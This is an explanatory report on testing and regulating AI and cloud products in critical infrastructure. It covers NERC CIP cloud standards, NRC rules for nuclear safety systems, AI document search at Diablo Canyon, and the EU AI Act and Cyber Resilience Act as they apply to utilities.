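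Operators who follow this work should search for "super intelligence" as well as "artificial intelligence". The executive order that introduced the new term, dated 29 September 2026, treats the two as covering the same technologies, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. The new name therefore does not change which products the 2025 guidance covers. NCCoE, a NIST centre, already uses the new term in the title of its *Cyber SI Profile*, a separate cybersecurity document. Some agencies still write "AI", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

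The new name could cause trouble in contracts because, as Giella notes, "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. A vendor required to disclose any "super intelligence" in its product could truthfully say that a chlorine model contains none. A buyer should instead ask about every component that learned from data.

### Carnegie's argument for acting early

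On 3 December 2026, a year after the joint guidance, the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, published its own agenda, *Load-Bearing*, by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026). They propose remedies based on established ways of introducing new technology into critical systems, and address them to federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies. They urge action now because they expect later corrections to be difficult and prohibitively expensive. They compare AI with the internet connections that utilities began to add in the 1990s, which have exposed the utilities to cyberattacks ever since.

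The comparison is a good argument for testing before purchase. A utility that has removed its manual controls, and no longer employs the people who used them, can't easily act on a bad test result. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace some human labour, which would leave fewer chances for people to step in. The comparison is a weaker argument for setting detailed pass marks now, since limits written for today's models could be wrong for next year's. A rule requiring operators to keep and practise a fallback would last longer.

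They also point out that infrastructure and AI rely on each other, because AI runs in data centres that need power, water and telecommunications. A grid operator's AI assistant could therefore fail in the blackout it is supposed to help with. The operator can test for this by running its next blackout drill twice, once with the assistant and once without it.

### Who can run the tests

Most utilities could replay old records or run a product in shadow mode. Few have a hardware-in-the-loop bench, and even fewer have people who can safely attack it. National laboratories have both and could test a product once for many buyers.

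The US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is working with AWS on AI tools for grid operators, the science news site AZoM reported in 2026. Researchers will run scenarios in the laboratory's Electricity Infrastructure Operating Center, using a secure AWS cloud environment. The tools combine learned models with knowledge of the physics of the grid, partly to reduce false answers from language models. They might help operators decide where to cut power during a wildfire or how to keep it on in a hurricane. The laboratory can simulate such events on demand, whereas a utility might wait years for one. However, AWS is helping to evaluate tools that it also supplies, and AZoM's article doesn't mention any pass marks. Buyers would learn more if the laboratory published its criteria and any failures, and tested other vendors' tools the same way.

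Idaho National Laboratory has its own power lines and substations for testing large physical equipment. In a 2007 experiment, engineers there wrecked a diesel generator by sending remote commands to a circuit breaker, a test no utility could sensibly run on a generator it needs.

A laboratory could do most of the second stage for the generator product, checking the one-way data flow, the switch that disables AI features, the return to the old method and the resistance to attack. If this cost $500,000, an assumed figure, 50 utilities could share it for $10,000 each. The results would apply only to the version and settings tested. A laboratory couldn't repeat the work for every monthly update of every product, so it should prioritize products that can act on equipment. Each utility would still have to test the product with its own sensors, staff and worn machines.

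Besides sharing laboratories, utilities could share evidence. If 50 utilities each had 40 generators, together they would see about 400 failures a year. They could collect the 30 failures needed to test for misses in about two months, including the 30 days of warning, while one utility alone would need nearly four years. The generators would have to be similar enough for a result on one to apply to another. CISA warns that a central store of operational data could help an attacker plan more targeted damage. The utilities could reduce that risk by sharing only the type of generator and the dates of each warning and failure, which is enough to count the misses.

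## Binding rules for the power grid, nuclear plants and the European market

Under CISA's joint guidance, a utility can decide that three days of testing are enough, but some utilities and vendors also have to follow binding rules. In North America, cybersecurity standards govern how companies protect the computers that run the power grid. US nuclear plants need the regulator's permission for some changes to safety equipment. The European Union regulates products, so most of its requirements apply to the vendor before a sale.

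| | North American grid standards | US nuclear safety systems | EU AI Act, infrastructure safety components | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must someone show before use? | The utility has security controls in place | The reactor stays safe even if the software fails | The vendor meets rules on risk, accuracy, oversight and security | The vendor meets security rules |
| Who checks? | Auditors, usually after the system is running | The regulator, in advance | The vendor | Usually the vendor |
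| What happens after an update? | The utility checks its controls and records the change | Engineers screen the change and may need new permission | A substantial, unplanned change needs a new assessment | A substantial change needs a new assessment, but most security fixes do not |
| What is left out? | Local distribution, and whether an AI product's output is right | Tools that don't affect plant safety | Security tools, and most products sold before the rules apply | Most stand-alone cloud services, and how well a product does its job |

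### Grid standards written for devices

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's reliability standards. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has to approve them, and NERC and six regional bodies audit the companies that must follow them. The cybersecurity standards, called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP), mostly cover equipment that operates at 100 kilovolts or more. FERC approved the first eight in 2008. *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, traces them to a voluntary standard from 2003.

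The basic unit of the CIP standards is a "programmable electronic device", such as a SCADA server or a PLC. A utility identifies the devices whose failure or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes, groups them into systems and rates each system as high, medium or low impact. The compliance consultant Alrich points out in *Back to the “Definitions Wars”?* that the standards cover only programmable electronic devices and the software on them.

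These rules work for a server in a locked room, where the utility can record the operating system, programs, open ports and patches, and name everyone who has a key. Before an update, engineers check that the software came from the vendor. But a cloud provider running the same program can move it to another machine without telling the utility.

FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) lists requirements that are hard to meet when a utility uses cloud services. The utility has to show that people with access have passed background checks, but those people work for the provider. It needs a record of the system's configuration, which providers often don't share. A provider is also unlikely to let a customer test its servers for weaknesses, though the standard accepts an assessment on paper. The standards don't forbid cloud services, but they don't mention them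 either, so a utility may be unable to prove that its service is secure even when it is.

In the year to September 2025, auditors found two companies that used cloud services for security, one to control building access and the other to check logins. Neither had a written agreement with its provider about who was responsible for what, and neither could show that it complied. A third company relied on a vendor to test a cloud-based door system every 24 months. The vendor missed the deadline, and the company had no check to catch this. FERC holds the utility responsible regardless of who does the work.

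Some vendors also advertised their cloud services as CIP compliant. The services could restrict access to a building, as one standard requires, but did not meet several others. A buyer can check such a claim in a day or two by asking the vendor for evidence that the service meets each numbered requirement.

A company that runs its control centre in the cloud can come under stricter rules by growing. A control centre that runs at least 1,500 MW of generation counts as medium impact. Suppose a company runs 1,450 MW of solar farms from a cloud-based control centre, which the lighter low-impact rules make possible. If it adds a 60 MW farm, it has to produce evidence that its cloud provider may be unable to supply. This is already happening at some smaller companies, according to *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services* (Folkerth, 2026), a presentation by a member of the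 team drafting NERC's cloud rules.

### NERC's cloud project

As a partial fix, FERC approved 11 revised CIP standards for virtualization in March 2026. Virtualization lets several software-based computers share one physical machine. The revisions let utilities manage changes without relying only on a fixed record of each configuration (FERC, 2026). They take effect on 1 July 2028, and utilities may adopt them earlier (ReliabilityFirst, *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026*). They will probably help most where a utility runs its own virtual machines, because they don't give it authority over a cloud provider's staff.

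Project 2023-09 deals with cloud services run by other companies. The drafting team spent the first eight months of 2025 trying to fit the cloud into the existing standards and found that it would have to change too much of them, so it decided to leave them almost untouched and write a parallel "100 series". A utility would choose between the two for each system, but any system with a cloud component would have to follow the new series. For example, a utility could keep its main control system under the old standards and put a cloud-hosted archive of readings under the new ones, as the training company HSI explains in *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026).

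The draft covers services as well as devices and keeps the 15-minute test. Its requirements set objectives, such as controlling who has access, and leave the method to the utility. The utility writes a security plan that explains how it and its provider meet each objective, and a senior manager reviews the plan at least every 15 months. This approach suits the cloud better but gives auditors less to measure against. Alrich notes that the central definition is almost the old one with "cyber services or systems" in place of "Cyber Asset".

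NERC raised the project to high priority in early 2026. In July it published draft text for four of the standards and took comments until 21 August. The team had planned to post a first ballot in September, while HSI expected voting later in 2026. None of the new standards is binding yet. The target for finishing them is the end of 2027, and FERC would still have to approve them.

On 1 December 2026 the US Department of Energy published 244 pages of advice on using cloud services for operational technology. In Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026), the consultant Patrick Miller praises the department for the detail of the advice and for accepting that staying off the cloud can be the right decision. But the advice is voluntary and not intended for regulatory use, so a utility can't cite it as evidence of compliance.

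In the meantime, a utility can test at almost no cost whether a provider could support an audit. Before signing a contract, it can ask for one month of change records and a list of staff with access, and note how long the provider takes to supply them. A provider that refuses to give these to a prospective customer will probably be no more helpful during an audit.

### AI in the control room

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine-learning tools that give control-room staff recommendations in real time. If misuse of such a tool could harm the grid within 15 minutes, the device it runs on falls under the CIP standards. A device used to forecast next week's demand probably does not. The standards concern access, changes and recovery, not whether the advice is correct, so a well-protected tool could still recommend opening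 the wrong breaker.

NERC has published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. It discusses the rapid growth of AI and the increasing complexity of the grid, according to the American Public Power Association. Utilities are not required to follow the paper.

AI does not appear to be among the industry's top security concerns either. A NERC survey reported in *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) ranked 21 security risks, with compromise of cloud systems 8th, attacks on AI tools 18th and regulatory lag 20th. The survey had only 88 responses, and 43 of them showed signs of fatigue with the number of risks, so the lower rankings are weak evidence.

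New York's utility regulator is starting by finding out where utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI within 60 days and submit their policies for managing it. The order only opened an inquiry, although Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* calls it an audit. The commission will compare the policies with accepted frameworks for governing AI. It is concerned about false answers, wrong settings, cyberattacks and products that fail in unfamiliar conditions. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, said it uses AI for customer service, inspections and finding equipment problems early.

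The order covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it applies to water utilities and outage forecasts, which the CIP standards do not cover. The lists may have gaps, because managers can't report AI tools that staff use without approval. A list also can't show whether a product works. For each product that can act on equipment, the commission could ask how long the utility tested it and when staff last ran the process without it. Those questions would add little paperwork.

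### Why nuclear safety systems wait longest

A failed safety system at a nuclear plant could lead to a release of radioactive material. The reactor protection system shuts the reactor down when a reading crosses a limit, and it has redundant channels so that one broken sensor can't prevent a shutdown. Channels that run the same software can still all fail because of the same fault, which is called a common-cause failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore expects a plant to analyse that risk and show that it could still shut down and cool the reactor, often with separate equipment that works differently.

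Nuclear plants don't need permission for every change. Under rule 50.59, engineers screen each change against a list of criteria. They must apply for a licence amendment if, for example, the change could cause a malfunction with a result the plant hasn't already analysed. Replacing a pump with one of the same design usually passes. A learned model in a safety system would be hard to clear this way, because engineers can't list all the ways it might be wrong. The NRC can take more than a year to review a new digital protection system, even one with conventional software that engineers can read line by line.

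The plant has to repeat the screening for each update. If a vendor retrained a model every month, the plant would have 12 changes a year to screen, any of which might need a new application. The NRC's cybersecurity guidance also recommends that data flow out of the most protected systems but not back in. Under that arrangement, a cloud service could receive readings from such a system but not send it commands.

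The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, published in 2023 for the years to 2027, prepares the agency's staff to review AI but sets no thresholds that a product must meet. It describes four levels of use, from level 1, where AI offers information and people decide, to level 4, where a machine acts without human intervention. In 2024 the NRC and the British and Canadian nuclear regulators published non-binding joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advise developers to keep using established nuclear safety engineering and to consider how serious a failure of the AI would be and how independently it acts. By both measures, a model that sorts maintenance records deserves much less scrutiny than one that can stop a reactor.

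### Document search at Diablo Canyon

US nuclear plants have accordingly begun using AI for paperwork. In November 2024 the utility PG&E and the start-up Atomic Canyon announced a document-search tool called Neutron Enterprise for the 2,256 MW Diablo Canyon plant in California. Utility Dive described it as the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant. The tool helps workers navigate millions of pages of technical reports and regulations, and PG&E installed it in stages, according to The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025).

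The tool does not control equipment, but executives at the plant and at Atomic Canyon told Utility Dive that it could eventually play a more direct part in construction and operations. Some lawmakers and AI experts have called for more guardrails for that reason. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports that the company has since launched an assistant for the whole industry. Inside a plant, its Neutron platform can connect to procedures, maintenance history and engineering records.

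A search tool can still contribute to an accident if, for example, it returns an old version of a procedure and a technician sets a valve to the wrong position. Testers could write 300 questions with known answers, including many about procedures that have changed, and count how often the tool returns the wrong document or misses the right one. By the rule of three, 300 correct results would show an error rate below 1% for questions of that kind. At ten minutes a question, the test takes an experienced worker about 50 hours. The plant should repeat it when the tool gains access to new records.

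### Infrastructure under the EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The preamble's examples are systems that monitor water pressure and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. A chatbot that drafts maintenance reports does not qualify, nor does a component used only for cybersecurity, such as an anomaly detector sold purely to spot attacks.

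A model that sets the chlorine dose is harder to classify. The act defines a safety component partly as one whose malfunction endangers people's health, which fits a model that could overdose the water. But the preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as ones that the system does not need in order to function. A waterworks can't function without a chlorine dose, so a vendor could argue that its model is part of ordinary process control. The act also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that do a narrow procedural task, and the vendor is the first to judge whether its system qualifies. Buyers should ask for the vendor's classification and its reasons in writing.

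The vendor of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, keep logs, let people oversee it, and make it accurate and secure enough for its purpose. The vendor must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. This is stricter than CISA's guidance, which calls for "sufficient" testing, but the vendor chooses the thresholds, so it could accept one wrong dose in 100 and still pass.

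For infrastructure safety components, the vendor also carries out the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the act's requirements. The vendor reviews its own quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system. No outside body has to examine the product before sale. The utility that uses the system must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee it, monitor its performance and keep its logs for at least six months.

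A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A model that keeps learning after its sale can avoid reassessment if the vendor described the changes in advance and included them in the first assessment. For a product like RLCore's continual-learning controller, a tester should therefore ask what limits the vendor declared and try to push the model past them. The tester could reasonably start with a day of replayed floods and sensor faults.

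The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure safety components, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts. A system on the market before its date is exempt until its design changes significantly. A waterworks that installs such a system in November 2027 could run it for years without the vendor having to carry out the assessment.

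### Connected products and their updates

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, whether or not they contain AI. This includes PLCs, SCADA programs and solar inverters. The Act also covers remote processing designed by or for the manufacturer if the product would lose one of its functions without it. An inverter maker from any country therefore has to secure both the inverter and the cloud service through which owners control it. A cloud service sold without a product generally falls under other EU law.

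The manufacturer may not sell a product with known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit. It must ship the product with secure default settings, which should make factory passwords like those the attackers used in Poland much rarer. It must also list the product's software components and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years.

Where technically feasible, the manufacturer must deliver security fixes separately from new features, so a plant can install a fix without accepting a new dosing model. Automatic security updates are the default for many products, but the preamble excludes industrial settings where they could disrupt operations. The act does not require a staged rollout, so a manufacturer could comply and still send a bad file to every customer at once, as CrowdStrike did.

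A product needs a new assessment after a change that affects its compliance or gives it a new purpose, but normally not after a security fix that lowers the risk and leaves its purpose the same. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

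Manufacturers can assess most products themselves, but some, such as firewalls, need an outside assessment. The European Commission's 2022 proposal also put industrial control systems on the list of products with stricter checks. The final law left them off, so a manufacturer can assess its own PLC.

### Too slow?

A consultant writing for Energy Central argued that the CIP requirements need a complete rewrite, which alone would take at least seven years. Delay also weakens security. Folkerth says on-site security software is becoming less capable and more expensive than cloud-based versions, so a utility may have weaker protection because it can't document the better product.

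The drafting team proposes the parallel series, which avoids rewriting the old standards first. About 85 companies commented, mostly positively, but many worried about keeping two sets of rules indefinitely. Some asked for field trials before final approval. Trials would delay approval, but the delay is worthwhile if they show whether cloud providers will hand over the evidence the new plans depend on.

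In Europe, supporters of the postponement made a fair argument that vendors could not comply properly before the technical standards were ready. But the delay also means that waterworks will buy products for another 16 months without the protection the act was meant to provide. Utilities can shorten that gap only by writing the act's requirements into their contracts.

### Too narrow?

NERC acknowledges in its roadmap that a growing share of operational technology falls outside the medium- and high-impact standards, according to the American Public Power Association. This includes systems at low-impact sites, outside operators and many smaller solar, wind and battery plants. In the Polish attack, intruders reached dozens of such sites in a day.

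NERC has begun to extend the rules, and since 1 April 2026 companies have had to identify when a vendor is connected remotely to a low-impact system and be able to disable the connection. pv magazine's *Navigating the new NERC requirements for vendor remote access* (2026) reports that many operators already had some controls but could not show that the controls worked, and that some could not tell whether a vendor was connected. An engineer can test both abilities by asking a vendor to log in unannounced, timing how long the staff take to notice, and then cutting the connection. The test takes an afternoon per site. The rule does not cover data that only flow outward.

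Wider rules cost companies money to follow. FERC estimated that another revision of the low-impact standard would cost each of 406 small companies about $34,000 in setup and paperwork over three years. That seems modest for a solar farm, but a small operator could spend the same amount on remote-access tests at every site.

### Too much trust in self-assessment?

According to the AI Act's preamble, the act limits outside assessment, at least at first, because outside certifiers have experience mainly with product safety and other AI systems pose different risks. Authorities can still demand documents from vendors that assess themselves, and breaking the high-risk rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher). But these controls mostly work after the product is in use. Outside checks can fail too, as Microsoft's certification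 of CrowdStrike's driver showed.

The same argument arose in the United States over the virtualization standards. NERC proposed letting utilities skip a requirement their systems can't meet, choose their own alternative protection and explain this to auditors later. The old process required approval for each exception. NERC said requests had fallen sharply and the change would reduce paperwork. FERC objected that utilities wouldn't have to report the exceptions. It approved the standards without requiring advance permission for exceptions, but told NERC to set clear criteria, make reporting mandatory and send FERC an annual summary.

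A buyer can email a vendor to request the thresholds, number of trials and test conditions behind a declaration of conformity, without waiting for a regulator to do so. If the vendor reports no wrong doses in 50 independent trials, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6% on the error rate. For a product that sets a dose every five minutes, that means up to roughly 17 wrong doses a day.
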